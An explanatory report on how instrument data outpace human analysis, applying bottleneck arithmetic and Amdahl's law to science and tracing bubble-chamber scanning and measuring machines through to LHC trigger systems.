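# Instrument data outgrowing human analysis in astronomy, particle physics and genomics

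## How a measurement becomes a finding, and what a bottleneck is

Particle physics, astronomy and genomics depend on instruments that produce data faster than scientists can analyze it. Laboratories and observatories have responded by hiring people to measure images, building automatic filters, recruiting volunteers, training machine-learning systems and, most recently, giving whole analyses to AI agents, which are language models that carry out many steps toward a goal on their own. Each response sped up part of the work but left other parts about as slow as before. The bottleneck of a research process is the stage whose capacity limits the output of the whole process. It can be found by listing the stages and doing some simple arithmetic.

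### The instruments and the stages

A collider detector surrounds the point where particle beams collide. CERN's *How a detector works* explains that charged particles set off tiny electrical signals as they cross the detector's layers, and that a magnetic field bends their paths by an amount that depends on their momentum. Further layers stop most of the particles and measure their energy. A survey telescope repeatedly photographs wide stretches of sky, while an ordinary telescope studies one object at a time. A DNA sequencer reads the order of the four chemical units, called bases, along a DNA molecule. A human genome has about 3 billion pairs of bases, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI).

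Seven stages lead from such an instrument to a finding that other scientists rely on: recording, selection, processing, classification, follow-up, explanation and review.

Recording means capturing the raw signal. Selection means deciding which records to keep or look at, and some of those decisions are irreversible. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, produces collisions every 25 nanoseconds, according to lecture slides by SMARTHEP, a European training network for physicists. That is 40 million collisions, or "events", a second, and the experiments have to choose immediately which ones to store.

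Physicists select events again during analysis. In *From 0-60 in 10 million seconds!* (ATLAS, 2012), a physicist at ATLAS, one of the LHC's large detectors, describes a search for a predicted particle. The analyst picks criteria, such as one muon (a heavy relative of the electron) above a certain momentum, and tests them on simulated events or on a small portion of the real ones set aside for this purpose. The analyst then keeps the criteria fixed whatever the result, because adjusting them to the result would bias it.

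Processing turns raw signals into measured quantities. Rubin Observatory, a survey telescope in Chile, takes exposures of about 30 seconds. Within 60 seconds, its software removes the camera's effects from each image, calibrates positions and brightnesses, subtracts an earlier image of the same patch of sky, measures what remains and sends automatic alerts about what has changed. Once a year, the observatory reprocesses all its images with the newest version of the software, which can also use algorithms too slow for the 60-second limit.

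Theory is already involved at this stage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of a thermometer, whose reading is evidence about a patient's temperature only if certain claims about how thermometers behave are true. The person using it may never have thought about those claims. SMARTHEP's slides make the same point about colliders. A detector measures voltages, currents and times, and physicists have to interpret these to identify the particle responsible. This is partly why they simulate the detector in detail, and an error in the simulation carries over into every later stage.

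Classification assigns a record to a known kind, such as spiral galaxy. Follow-up is a new measurement or experiment to test or identify something in the first data. For example, astronomers look more closely at a new point of light with a second telescope, or biologists test what a change in a gene does to a cell. Nobody can look at the same collision twice, so a collider physicist with a faint signal usually waits for more collisions. That helps only if the result is short of data. The ATLAS physicist distinguishes "statistics limited" results, which more data will sharpen, from "systematics limited" results, where the uncertainty lies in the method, which somebody has to understand better.

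An explanation is an account of why the data are as they are. In review, other people check a result before anyone relies on it. At ATLAS, the analyst reports regularly to a working group, then writes a detailed note for an internal committee, then answers comments from the entire collaboration. The paper then goes to a journal, whose referees may ask for further changes. The whole analysis takes from a few months to a year or more.

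The stages do not always come in this order. An analyst who gets a strange result goes back to selection or processing, and an explanation often has to wait for another round of follow-up.

### Why a label is not an explanation

Scientists use "interpretation" to mean both classification and explanation, although one can be far harder than the other, as with exploding stars.

To classify a supernova, astronomers take its spectrum, which is its light spread out by wavelength. A supernova is type Ia if its spectrum near peak brightness shows no hydrogen and has a dip near 6150 ångströms caused by silicon (José 2026, *Nucleosynthesis in Type Ia Supernovae, Classical Novae, and Type I X-Ray Bursts*). If the spectrum lacks both hydrogen and the silicon dip, the supernova is type Ib or Ic. *Multiwavelength view of circumstellar interaction in supernovae* (2025) calls this kind of classification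 "purely observational", and a person or a program could apply the criteria without a theory of why stars explode.

The label is useful even without an explanation of what causes the event. Type Ia supernovae are remarkably uniform, and astronomers used them as distance markers to discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. They still don't know what kind of star system produces these explosions. Kupfer, Scaringi and colleagues (2025), in *The supernova Ia progenitor problem in the 2040s*, count this question among the most significant unresolved ones in astrophysics.

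It is well established that the exploding object is a white dwarf, the dense carbon and oxygen remnant of a dead star, and that a companion star is involved. In one account, the white dwarf draws matter from an ordinary companion until it approaches a limit of about 1.4 times the mass of the Sun. In a rival account, the companion is another white dwarf, and the two spiral together and merge. José sees problems with both, because it is hard for a white dwarf to gain that much mass and astronomers know of few pairs heavy enough to explode by merging. In other models, a layer of helium detonates first and sets off the rest of the star. How the burning spreads through the star is also uncertain. The most successful models start with a slow flame that later turns into a supersonic detonation, but their main weakness is explaining what causes the change.

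Kupfer and colleagues expect surveys to find thousands of candidate star systems by the 2040s, but they do not expect this to settle the matter. Astronomers lack rapid series of follow-up spectra covering each full orbit, from which they could work out the masses of the two stars and what passes between them. So far they have three confirmed systems for the merger account and two candidates for the helium one. A perfect automatic classifier for supernovae would improve the statistics but would not fix the shortage of follow-up spectra. In November 2026, *Type Ia-CSM Supernovae. I. Uniform Light-Curve Characterization and Inference* (2026) still listed both the progenitor systems and the explosion mechanism as open questions.

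The two activities are not completely separate. The supernova SN 2002ic showed hydrogen some months after its peak, which under a strict reading of the classification rule should have excluded it from type Ia. Astronomers traced the hydrogen to gas around the star, and that explanation let them keep the type Ia classification.

### The slowest stage and the untouched share

When records flow steadily through a series of stages, each with its own staff or machines, total output equals the capacity of the slowest stage. eCampusOntario's *The Sequential Processes and the Bottleneck*, a chapter of an operations-management textbook, describes a production line with steps of 3, 10 and 5 minutes. At full speed, the 3-minute step turns out twenty units an hour, but the 10-minute step can process only six, so fourteen an hour pile up in front of it. The worker at the 5-minute step is idle half the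 time.

Suppose the manager buys a machine that does the 3-minute step in 3 seconds. Output stays at six an hour, and the pile grows by almost 1,200 an hour. Cutting the 10-minute step to 5 minutes would have doubled output to twelve an hour. Cutting it further, to 1 minute, would add nothing, because the last step can handle only twelve an hour and would become the new bottleneck.

In research, the backlog at a bottleneck is data that nobody has examined. A factory can slow its first step to match the rest, but scientists are reluctant to slow an expensive instrument, so they let the backlog grow or throw some of the data away.

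The slowest-stage rule covers how many findings come out per year, but not how long one project takes, since a project has to go through every stage. A second worker at the 10-minute step would double the output of the line, but each unit would still need 18 minutes of work. Amdahl's law, named after the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl, applies to the duration of a single project. Amdahl (1967) was writing about computers with many processors and used no equation. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary programs were housekeeping that apparently had to run in sequence, so Amdahl argued that effort on the parallel part was "wasted unless it is accompanied by achievements in sequential processing rates" of nearly the same size.

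The formula is short. Set the original duration of the project to 1. Let p be the share of that time that somebody manages to accelerate, and s the factor by which it gets faster. The accelerated part now takes p/s, the rest still takes 1 − p, and therefore

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

A ten-month project with eight months of analysis and two months of waiting for a telescope has p = 0.8. If AI makes the analysis 100 times as fast, the eight months shrink to about two and a half days, and the whole project takes 2.08 months, which is 4.8 times as fast as before. The overall speed-up can't exceed 5, however large s is, because the two months of waiting remain. Waiting now makes up 96% of the project, and halving it would raise the speed-up to 9.3.

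| Share of time accelerated (p) | Speed-up if that share goes 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

The overall speedup depends mostly on p, which people rarely measure. One exception is *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), a paper on the use of AI in computer systems research, which reports a survey of 31 PhD students. Designing algorithms took 21.5% of their time and evaluating them took 20.1%. The paper shows AI automating these two stages. If both took no time and nothing else changed, a project would go about 1.7 times as fast.

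The formula assumes that nothing else changes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to chip design, where making a stage that takes a fifth of the time 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.235. The paper warns against reading too much into this result, because AI agents may also speed up specification, debugging and verification, which would raise p, and because real workflows are not a neat sequence of steps.

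An older objection comes from *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988), which reported three programs at Sandia National Laboratories whose sequential share was between 0.4% and 0.8%. Amdahl's formula limits the speed-up for such programs to about 200 on 1,024 processors, but the Sandia group got more than 1,000. They used the extra power to solve a much larger problem in about the same time, rather than the same problem in less time, and the sequential steps, such as loading the program, did not grow with the problem. Gustafson thought people normally use faster machines this way.

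Scientists who can analyze data quickly will presumably also ask bigger questions. Whether they then escape Amdahl's ceiling depends on whether the slow stages grow with the problem. A program has to load only once, however large the problem is. But if every new candidate in a survey needs its own telescope observation, the slow part grows in step with the analysis and the ceiling applies again. Gustafson's reasoning fits best where one good data set can answer many questions.

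### Which sciences have the most to gain

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (November 2025), turbulence researcher Karthik Duraisamy applies Amdahl's law to whole fields of science and engineering. Duraisamy sorts research bottlenecks into five kinds: deep intelligence (insight and theory), routine labour (such as cleaning data and writing simple code), experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and verification (including safety certification and peer review). AI mainly speeds up deep intelligence and routine labour, along with some parts of experiments and verification.

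Perfect AI would speed up pure mathematics by a factor of about 10, because experiments cost next to nothing, a computer can check some proofs in milliseconds, and perhaps 90% of what slows mathematicians down is thinking and routine work that AI could take over. Duraisamy puts that share at perhaps 30% in commercial aviation, where people still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, convince regulators and replace fleets, so even perfect AI would give a speed-up of only about 1.4. Duraisamy gives no figure for drugs and materials. An AI system might design a promising drug candidate in hours, but making it and testing it in mice and then in people takes years.

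These shares are guesses, as Duraisamy acknowledges. The speed-ups are also upper limits. With p = 0.9, mathematicians whose AI made them 10 times as fast at the thinking and the routine work would be only 5.3 times as fast overall. The order of the fields is more believable than the numbers. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives a similar order, in which formal and theoretical disciplines are likely to speed up most at first, while progress in the others depends on how well they can remove bottlenecks in validation. Work on some of these bottlenecks has begun. Companies already carry out single stages of biomedical research for hire and could do the same for AI systems, and software that matches patients to clinical trials may shorten recruitment. Duraisamy also allows that the shares could shift once AI crosses some threshold, and that the five kinds of bottleneck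 affect one another.

Duraisamy also argues that AI takes over a task most readily when success is clear and easy to check, and when there are data to learn from. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, does in seconds what used to fill a doctoral thesis, but Duraisamy reckons that researchers first spent something like 100,000 PhD-years producing its training data.

Duraisamy gives no estimate for particle physics, astronomy or genomics. Much of the work in these fields happens on computers, as in mathematics, which suggests a large p. But they also need accelerators, telescopes, laboratory experiments and committees, all of which are slower than software. If AI reduces some stages to almost no time, which stage sets the pace?

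## Bubble-chamber photographs and the people who measured them, 1952 to the 1970s

In the 1950s, particle physicists began using a new detector, the bubble chamber, which produced photographs much faster than anyone could measure them. Laboratories first hired people to do the measuring, then built machines to do part of it. By the mid-1960s the machines were fast enough that physicists disagreed about which human tasks still delayed the rest of the analysis, and whether computers should take over those tasks too.

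### What a bubble-chamber photograph shows

Donald Glaser invented the bubble chamber at the University of Michigan in 1952. It is a tank of liquid, often liquid hydrogen, held under high pressure so that it doesn't boil even above its normal boiling point. In the article *Old data, new insights* (2025), the British research council STFC explains that a sudden drop in pressure makes the liquid unstable, and it begins to boil along the paths of charged particles, which release energy as they pass and leave trails of tiny bubbles. Several cameras photograph the trails from different angles so that physicists can reconstruct them in three dimensions.

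Physicists had previously used cloud chambers, where droplets form along a particle's path through a gas. Two cloud-chamber groups that Luis Alvarez, who led the main bubble-chamber group at Berkeley, knew well each measured one or two events a day (Alvarez 1966, *Round-Table Discussion on Bubble Chambers*). Beam particles collide far more often in a bubble chamber because it contains a liquid, which is much denser than a gas. Bubble chambers produced about a hundred times as many interesting events, according to the introduction to Hough's lecture *A Computer Learns To See* (1962).

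In a bubble-chamber photograph, the bend of a track in the magnetic field gives the particle's momentum, the density of bubbles gives its speed, and momentum and speed together give its mass. Physicists then check whether energy and momentum balance at the vertex, the point where the tracks meet. If they don't, an uncharged particle, which leaves no bubbles, may have carried off the difference. At high energies a track may bend away from a straight line by only a few bubble diameters, so the measurements have to be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimeter.

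### Scanning and measuring by hand

Scanners looked at every photograph and noted which contained an interesting interaction. Measurers then recorded precise positions along the tracks in those photographs.

Laboratories already had a model for hiring scanners. At Bristol, the physicist Cecil Powell studied particle tracks in photographic emulsions, and a plate of four square centimeters took 60 hours to scan. His group hired its first scanner in 1939. In *Human Computers as Instruments*, Creţu describes how Powell convinced colleagues that young women with no training in physics could do this work accurately.

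Madeleine Znoy scanned bubble-chamber film at CERN and described the job in an interview published by CERN. Scanners worked in complete darkness with three projectors, one for each camera angle, and applied criteria set by physicists. At first they used pencil and paper to record the position of each interaction and describe what they saw. Scanning went on around the clock, with women working between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. and men, often students, working nights. Shifts lasted only four hours because the work strained the eyes. Znoy once scanned 750 images in a shift. The physicists thought she must have missed something, but everything was correct.

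Even that pace was slow compared with the cameras. The CERN physicist Brian Powell reported in *The Analysis of Track Chamber Photographs Using Flying Spot Digitizers* (1966) that three bubble chambers at CERN were producing over 300,000 photographs a week at the end of 1965. Looking at each photograph once at Znoy's record speed would have taken 400 shifts a week. An ordinary pace was probably much slower. A Berkeley scanning report, printed with Alvarez's talk, records one operator going through about 76 frames an hour.

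The bottleneck could change from one experiment to the next, even at the same laboratory. Paul Hough, a physicist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, explained that a typical experiment needed about 100,000 exposures to find a few tens or hundreds of events with "strange" particles, an unusual type physicists were then trying to understand. When the events were very rare, scanning was the bottleneck. But physicists soon learned how to produce a new particle more often, and then they had more events than they could measure. Hough called measuring "excruciatingly slow". In experiments with several thousand events, record-keeping and following up doubtful cases could also take a huge amount of work.

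### Machines that measured tracks

Alvarez planned how to measure bubble-chamber film before there was much of it. In 1955, when the largest working hydrogen bubble chamber was 4 inches across, he asked the US Atomic Energy Commission for money to build a 72-inch one. Most physicists thought track chambers were wonderful for exploring but too slow for experiments that needed statistics. Alvarez was sure the Commission would turn the project down unless it came with a way to process the data, so the proposal also described a measuring machine. Stevenson (1993), in *Bubbles 40, The Berkeley Programme*, quotes Alvarez's later recollection that nobody had yet proposed semiautomatic measuring devices or used computers to reconstruct the tracks.

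The machine began operating in mid-1956. Its users called it the Franckenstein, after Jack Franck, one of the two people who supervised its design. An operator drove it along each track while it punched positions onto cards. A computer then reconstructed the track in space, calculated the momentum and tested which particles would fit. A later version measured about 10 events an hour. It was a great improvement on cloud-chamber methods, but the operator's pace still limited its speed.

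Hough and Brian Powell tried to remove that limit. They met at CERN in 1959, where a colleague organized a "Crazy Ideas" seminar to encourage them. They chose to work on measuring rather than scanning because it seemed much more feasible. With the Franckenstein, a person guided the machine as it measured each track in turn. Hough and Powell wanted a machine that measured every bubble in the picture, so that a person could indicate which bubbles mattered in a separate, earlier step.

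Their flying-spot digitizer became known as the Hough-Powell device, or HPD. A spinning disk with narrow slits produced a spot of light about 0.015 millimeters wide, which crossed the film about 1,500 times to cover a picture. When the spot passed over a bubble's image, the film let less light through, and the machine sent the bubble's position to a computer.

The computer then had tens of thousands of positions but no information about which ones belonged to the event. An operator at a separate table therefore had to search the film beforehand and mark three rough points on each interesting track. The computer drew a curve through the three points and kept only the positions close to it. The physicists called the band around the curve a "road" and the operators "road makers". The first plan was to paint the roads over the tracks as colored bands. A later plan was to put them on separate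 pieces of film as masks, but lining up each mask with its picture caused too much trouble.

The Hough-Powell Device (HPD) no longer had to wait for an operator while measuring, but somebody still had to look at every photograph and mark every track. Its development took nearly six years and grew from part-time work for one or two people to full-time work for more than thirty.

Powell compared the HPD's measurements of 691 bubble-chamber events with measurements that people had made of the same events on conventional machines. The main worry was that the HPD might occasionally make a large error that led physicists to misidentify an event without any obvious warning.

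| Result | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretations agreed | 668 | 96.7% |
| HPD led to a false interpretation | 11 | 1.6% |
| Hand measurement led to a false interpretation | 7 | 1.0% |
| Disagreement not resolved | 5 | 0.7% |

The difference between 11 errors and 7 is small enough to be chance, so the comparison supports Powell's view that the machine was approaching human reliability. But the comparison covered only measuring, since people had already found these events and made the roads.

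The HPD could also select pictures without human help, but only simple ones. It processed 1,200 photographs an hour from one experiment with spark chambers, detectors in which sparks mark a particle's path. Its decisions to accept or reject a picture matched human decisions about 92% of the time. Spark-chamber film was easier because the experimenters had usually removed most of the unwanted tracks when they chose which events to photograph. The HPD handled 70 events an hour on bubble-chamber film with full human guidance.

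Alvarez's group at Berkeley built a different machine, the Spiral Reader, which still needed an operator but left that person much less to do. *SLAC Spiral Reader Project* (Anderson, Budenaers and colleagues, 1968) describes a similar machine at Stanford, whose optics sent one copy of the image to a viewing table and another to a scanning drum. The operator centered the machine on the vertex, and it swept around that point in a spiral, recording what it crossed. A program called POOH then picked out the tracks leading away from the vertex. It succeeded unaided on more than 90% of tracks. For the others, such as tracks that crossed at a small angle, the operator marked an extra "crutch point".

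The Spiral Reader was once considered a failure, but by 1966 a single operator could sometimes measure more than 150 events an hour on it. Two physicists sent by the British government compared it with the Franckenstein on large samples of events, and one of them, Silverio Almeida, told Alvarez that the Spiral Reader was no less accurate.

### Alvarez's arithmetic

At a conference on instruments at Stanford in September 1966, Alvarez treated measuring as a production problem. American laboratories were measuring about two million events a year. They owned about $15 million worth of scanning and measuring equipment and spent another $13 million a year, $8 million of it on technicians' salaries. The government had warned them not to expect more money. Alvarez therefore proposed to judge a system by the number of usefully measured events per dollar. Greater accuracy would only add to the cost,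 because turbulence in the liquid and distortion of the film already blurred the tracks.

The number of events that Alvarez's group measured each year had been doubling every 1.6 years. At first the group built more Franckensteins and hired more people, until it had about six machines and could not afford more staff. Alvarez estimated that reaching a million events a year this way would have taken about 1,000 employees. The estimate looks reasonable, because a million events would have taken 500 people working 2,000 hours a year at the 1960 rate of about one event per employee-hour, and efficiency had already fallen once as the growing group needed more supervisors and coordinators. At the 1966 rate of five events per employee-hour, 100 people would have been enough.

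Most of the improvement came from better machines. In the year to June 1966, the group's one Spiral Reader measured 307,667 events, 55% of the total, in 15% of the machine hours. The four remaining Franckensteins measured 180,164 events in more than four times as many hours.

A Spiral Reader operator measured about 100 events an hour on average, but the group as a whole managed only 5 per employee-hour because most of its members scanned film, supervised, or kept work moving between the stages. Alvarez nonetheless concluded that measuring was still a major part of the job and that further savings could come from it.

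The argument used a method from operations research, which Alvarez credited to wartime work on how best to hunt submarines with a limited force. Change one thing, hold everything else constant, and see how much the output changes. Let R be the number of events per hour for an individual measurer and r the number per employee-hour for the whole group. Alvarez calculated

k = (δr/r) / (δR/R),

where δr and δR are small changes in the two rates. If k is 1, a 10% improvement in individual measuring speed raises the group's output by 10%. If k is 0, it adds nothing. Alvarez put k a little below 1 for the Spiral Reader. Repainting the machine, on the other hand, would have a k of zero. (The second Spiral Reader was bright orange and the first dark green.)

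A high k makes sense if measuring is the slowest stage and the rest of the staff can keep it supplied. But Alvarez acknowledged that doubling the measuring speed would slightly less than double output, because some potential measurers would have to move to scanning and coordination. The group had already shut down five older machines, partly because it was running out of people to operate them. If measuring kept getting faster, k would presumably have fallen and scanning would have become the bottleneck.

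In 1966, though, small savings in measuring time still mattered a lot. At 120 events an hour, the Spiral Reader took 30 seconds per event, or 10 seconds for each of the three camera views. The operator spent part of this time moving the film stage to mark crutch points and the ends of short tracks. A new laser device would let the operator mark them without moving the stage. If it saved one second per view, R would rise by about 10% and r by about 8%. The group would gain roughly 10 events an hour (8% of 120), as many as a Franckenstein produced, without paying for another machine or the four people needed to run it full time.

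Alvarez then applied the test to the rival HPD group at Berkeley. As he understood it, that system's output depended only on how many road makers it had and how fast they worked, so a faster digitizer would not increase it. Yet when he asked about progress, the developers quoted the speed at which events passed through the digitizer.

Alvarez was not a neutral judge, and he gave no figures for the HPD's output, which might still have been higher than the Spiral Reader's. But his criticism is sound wherever road making limits output. Powell's article has the same gap. It gives digitizer speeds for five experiments but not how long the roads took to make. CERN had three road-making tables, so each would have had to prepare about 23 events for every hour a digitizer ran at 70 events an hour. If they prepared fewer, a faster digitizer would not have increased CERN's output.

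Events per dollar measured only the production of data. Alvarez said it would be horrifying to judge the value of a discovery by a rule fixed in advance. CERN's 1973 discovery of weak neutral currents, one of the most important bubble-chamber results, still required much work after measurement. Neutrons could produce events that looked like the new interaction, so physicists had to calculate how many such events to expect. The expected number was only 15% of the signal, which made the discovery convincing (Wenninger 2004, *In the tracks of the bubble chamber*).

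### The dispute over human scanners

Neither machine could replace the person who looked at the film first, and physicists disagreed about whether to try to build one that could. The historian Peter Galison (1992) argues in *Fortran, physics, and human nature* that every proposal for dealing with the photographs also involved a view of what a physicist is, and even what a human being is.

Lew Kowarski, who had headed CERN's Data Handling Division, favored automation. He encouraged Hough and Powell from the beginning and started work on a second digitizer, which used a cathode-ray tube. Powell said such machines were meant to reduce human intervention as far as possible. Hough wanted a system that could later lead to automatic scanning, and this was the main reason for sending every bubble position to the computer rather than discarding the unwanted ones first.

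Alvarez thought people should continue to scan the photographs. He told the Stanford conference that people were better at scanning than anything engineers could build into a computer, and used the discovery of Pluto to explain why. Astronomers had used a device that rapidly alternated two photographs of the same stars taken at different times, so an observer could immediately see one moving dot among hundreds of thousands of fixed ones. A computer would have had to measure all the stars in both pictures, compare the lists, and eliminate every known moving object. Alvarez doubted that automatic scanning would arrive in time to help with the physics of the day, though he thought it might contribute to some revival 25 years later.

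Galison (1999), in *Author's Response*, finds three commitments behind Alvarez's position. Alvarez wanted to get as many pictures as possible from each hour of labor, with machines doing the repetitive parts. He also believed that people would remain better than machines at noticing the unexpected. Finally, he thought the important physics lay in finding completely unknown particles, which he called "zoo-ons", rather than in measuring known ones a little more precisely.

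The second point was the strongest in the 1960s, and Powell's description of the HPD supports it. The program searched for specified patterns in specified regions. If a reference mark lay just outside its specified region, the computer reported only that it had found nothing. Early attempts at unaided recognition were also limited. A program that George Rabinowitz wrote at Brookhaven linked nearby bubbles into pieces of track in about 5 seconds per photograph, but by early 1962 it had not been used to determine whether three tracks met at a common vertex.

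The two sides differed less in practice than in principle. The HPD relied on human road makers, while Alvarez's Spiral Reader relied on a pattern-recognition program to find most of the tracks. In *Where Engine Grease Meets Up With Experimental Results* (1997), Panofsky, a former director of the Stanford accelerator laboratory, criticized Galison for suggesting a sharper break between the systems than there was. He had a point about the machines. The two sides disagreed mostly about what to automate next, and this affected where laboratories put their money and people.

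Galison (1999), in *What can particle physicists count on?*, distinguishes an "image" tradition, which worked with pictures of individual events, from a "logic" tradition, which counted large numbers of events electronically. Many physicists in the logic tradition rejected Alvarez's factory-like organization because they wanted to build, run and analyze their own experiments. Electronic detectors like theirs eventually replaced film.

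### How the film era ended

Automatic scanning made more progress than Alvarez had expected. Howard White's group at Berkeley developed a system, DAPR, which was approaching routine use by 1968, according to White, Britton and colleagues (*DAPR*, 1968). *Finding Events in a Sea of Bubbles* (White, 1971) describes a system that took film straight from the developing process and found and measured events without manual help. It stored a digital summary of the film, and a program then searched the summary for the events that physicists wanted.

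Many laboratories nevertheless continued to use people. CERN's *'Reading' bubble chamber pictures with the Spiral Reader eyes* (1974) describes human scanners examining the pictures before the machine measured the tracks, and Znoy was still at a scanning table in 1976. Jank's *ERASME* (1974) presents a CERN system that combined scanning, preliminary measurement and precise measurement in one facility. According to STFC, automated analysis had replaced many of the scanning teams by the late 1970s, but some of the film went unanalyzed because there was too much of it.

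The problem of scanning bubble-chamber film has outlasted the detectors. Andy Chisholm at the University of Birmingham has been digitizing old film and had finished 7,800 images from one CERN chamber by August 2025. Chisholm was still marking tracks by hand then and hoped to automate the work with AI. The project has been largely one person's work, so it is weak evidence of what a well-funded team could do now.

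Physicists never had to finish automating film scanning because they stopped producing film. In a wire chamber, a passing particle creates an electrical signal on nearby wires, so its position can go directly to a computer without a photograph. CERN's largest bubble chamber ran until 1984. Wenninger attributes the end of bubble-chamber programs in the mid-1980s to wire chambers, better electronics and the move to colliders. Bubble chambers were poorly suited to colliders because the liquid in the chamber served as the target, while a collider makes two beams meet in a vacuum.

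Faster scanning could not fix another weakness of bubble chambers. As Panofsky pointed out, operators had to expand the chamber before they knew whether an interesting event would occur, which made rare events hard to find among the common ones. Later hybrid systems put electronic detectors around the chamber and fired the camera flash only when the detector signals looked promising. This saved film and scanning time, but scanners could not go back and examine events that had not been photographed. Collider experiments would soon apply the same kind of selection to nearly every collision.

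## Collider triggers that discard most collisions unseen, 1980s to 2026

Bubble-chamber groups could store all their film and then look for faster ways to examine it. Collider detectors have always produced far more data than anyone could store, so a system called the trigger selects a few collisions as they happen and deletes the rest. Human scanners no longer make the first selection, but physicists cannot go back to the collisions the trigger deletes.

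### Why a collider cannot keep everything

An event at the LHC is a crossing of two bunches of protons, which now produces about 50 collisions at once. The figure of 40 million a second is a maximum, because some of the slots for bunches are empty, and the real rate is about 30 million crossings a second. At ATLAS and at CMS, the LHC's other general-purpose detector, a full record of one event takes up about 1 megabyte. At the maximum rate, that comes to

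40 million events per second × 1 megabyte = 40 terabytes per second,

which is also the figure that Gligorov and Doglioni (2024), in *Summary of the trigger systems of the Large Hadron Collider experiments*, give for recording everything. It would fill a 20-terabyte hard drive every half second. An experiment typically stores about 1 gigabyte a second, or one part in 40,000.

Cheaper disks have not made it practical to store all the data. ALEPH, a detector at the LHC's predecessor LEP, produced 1.36 gigabytes a second in 1989, when a gigabyte of disk cost about $10,000, according to Gligorov and Reković's *Review of real-time data processing for collider experiments* (2023). Storing everything would have cost $13,600 for each second of running. By 2009 a gigabyte cost about 10 cents, but storing 40 terabytes a second at the LHC would still have cost $4,000 a second. Disks had become 100,000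 times cheaper, but the cost of storing everything had fallen less than fourfold because the LHC produced far more data. Distributing all the data to the people who analyze them would be even less practical than recording them.

Physicists don't want most of these events. *Commissioning and early physics analysis with the ATLAS and CMS experiments* (2010) points out that known processes occur far more often than new ones and obscure them. It also describes the scanning teams of the film era as a "human" trigger and repeats a rumor that physicists were the worst scanners.

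Most later triggers at proton colliders follow the basic design of the one at UA1, a CERN experiment of the 1980s. UA1's central chamber took 25 milliseconds to read out, so two fast stages used the outer parts of the detector to cut 250,000 beam crossings a second to about 20. A third stage reconstructed each remaining event in full and kept about 5 a second. The Tevatron, an American collider, had 2.5 million crossings a second, and its experiments each kept about 100 (*Top Quark Physics at the Tevatron*, 2010).

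| Experiment | Crossings per second | Events per second in the main stored stream | Share stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA1, 1980s | 250,000 | 5 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Tevatron experiments | 2.5 million | 100 | 1 in 25,000 |
| CMS, 2018 | 30 million | 1,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| CMS, 2026 | 30 million | 3,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The rate of crossings rose 120-fold in four decades, but the share stored rose only fivefold.

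### One event in the CMS trigger

When two bunches cross inside CMS, the detector holds its measurements in electronic buffers while the first stage of the trigger, Level 1, decides whether to keep them. Level 1 has about 4 microseconds, during which another 160 bunch slots pass. It uses coarse data from the calorimeters, which measure energy, and the muon detectors. It receives no data from the tracker, the innermost part of the detector, which records the paths of charged particles. Reading out the tracker's innermost layers for every crossing would require more cables, whose material would disturb the particles.

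Level 1 runs on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. It checks each event against 141 purpose-built conditions and passes any event that meets at least one (*Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment*, 2026). A condition might require two muons above certain momenta. About 100,000 events a second pass, roughly 1 in 300, and the buffers overwrite the rest.

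CMS reads out the whole detector for each event that passes and sends the data to the high-level trigger, software running on a large computer farm. In *Data squeezing in CMS* (2026), Donato gives an average of half a second per event and a farm of about 50,000 processors, the number needed to handle 100,000 events a second. The software is a faster version of the programs that physicists later use for analysis. It runs the quickest checks first and reconstructs full tracks only for events that pass them.

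The standard condition for a pair of muons requires one to have a momentum of at least 17 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) perpendicular to the beam and the other at least 8 GeV. One GeV is roughly the energy in a proton's mass. An event with two 5 GeV muons and nothing else of interest would fail here. About 3,000 events a second pass and go to permanent storage. CMS normally starts reconstructing them in full after about 48 hours.

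### Ways to discard less

*Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment* (2024) lists five limits on how many events CMS can keep: detector readout speed, processing time in the high-level trigger, bandwidth for sending data out, computing power for full reconstruction, and storage. The readout limit of about 100,000 events a second is built into the detector. CMS can relax some of the others by spending more, and it has also found two ways to work around the limits.

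One approach is to store less about each event. In 2011, the LHC was producing more collisions, and CMS had raised its thresholds to keep the trigger rate under control. As a result, it could no longer search for new particles of relatively low mass that decay into two jets, which are sprays of particles from a quark or gluon. In the last weeks of that year's run, CMS tried a method it calls scouting, saving only the jets that the high-level trigger had already reconstructed and not the raw detector data. The records were about a hundred times smaller, so CMS could lower the thresholds again.

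By 2026, scouting recorded 30,000 to 50,000 events a second, up to half of everything Level 1 accepted. Each took about 25 kilobytes, so the whole stream used about as much bandwidth as 800 full events a second. Scouting requires only about 300 GeV of total jet momentum, compared with about 1,000 GeV for the standard triggers, and accepts pairs of muons with as little as 3 GeV each. According to Donato, it enabled the LHC's first search below 60 GeV for new particles that decay into pairs of tau leptons, which are heavier relatives of the muon. However, physicists cannot go back to the raw data and reconstruct a scouting event again with better software.

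The other method, parking, keeps the raw data and postpones the reconstruction. In 2018, CMS parked about 10 billion events containing particles with bottom quarks, then reconstructed them in 2019 while the accelerator was off. Parking deliberately creates a backlog, which makes sense when computing is the bottleneck and the accelerator regularly stops for long periods.

LHCb, an experiment designed to study particles containing bottom quarks, went further and removed its hardware trigger. That trigger could pass at most 1 million events a second and relied on simple momentum thresholds, so it caught only about 40–50% of the bottom-quark decays that produced hadrons (particles made of quarks) or electrons. As the beams became more intense, the trigger had to reject more events, and the number of useful hadronic decays stopped rising.

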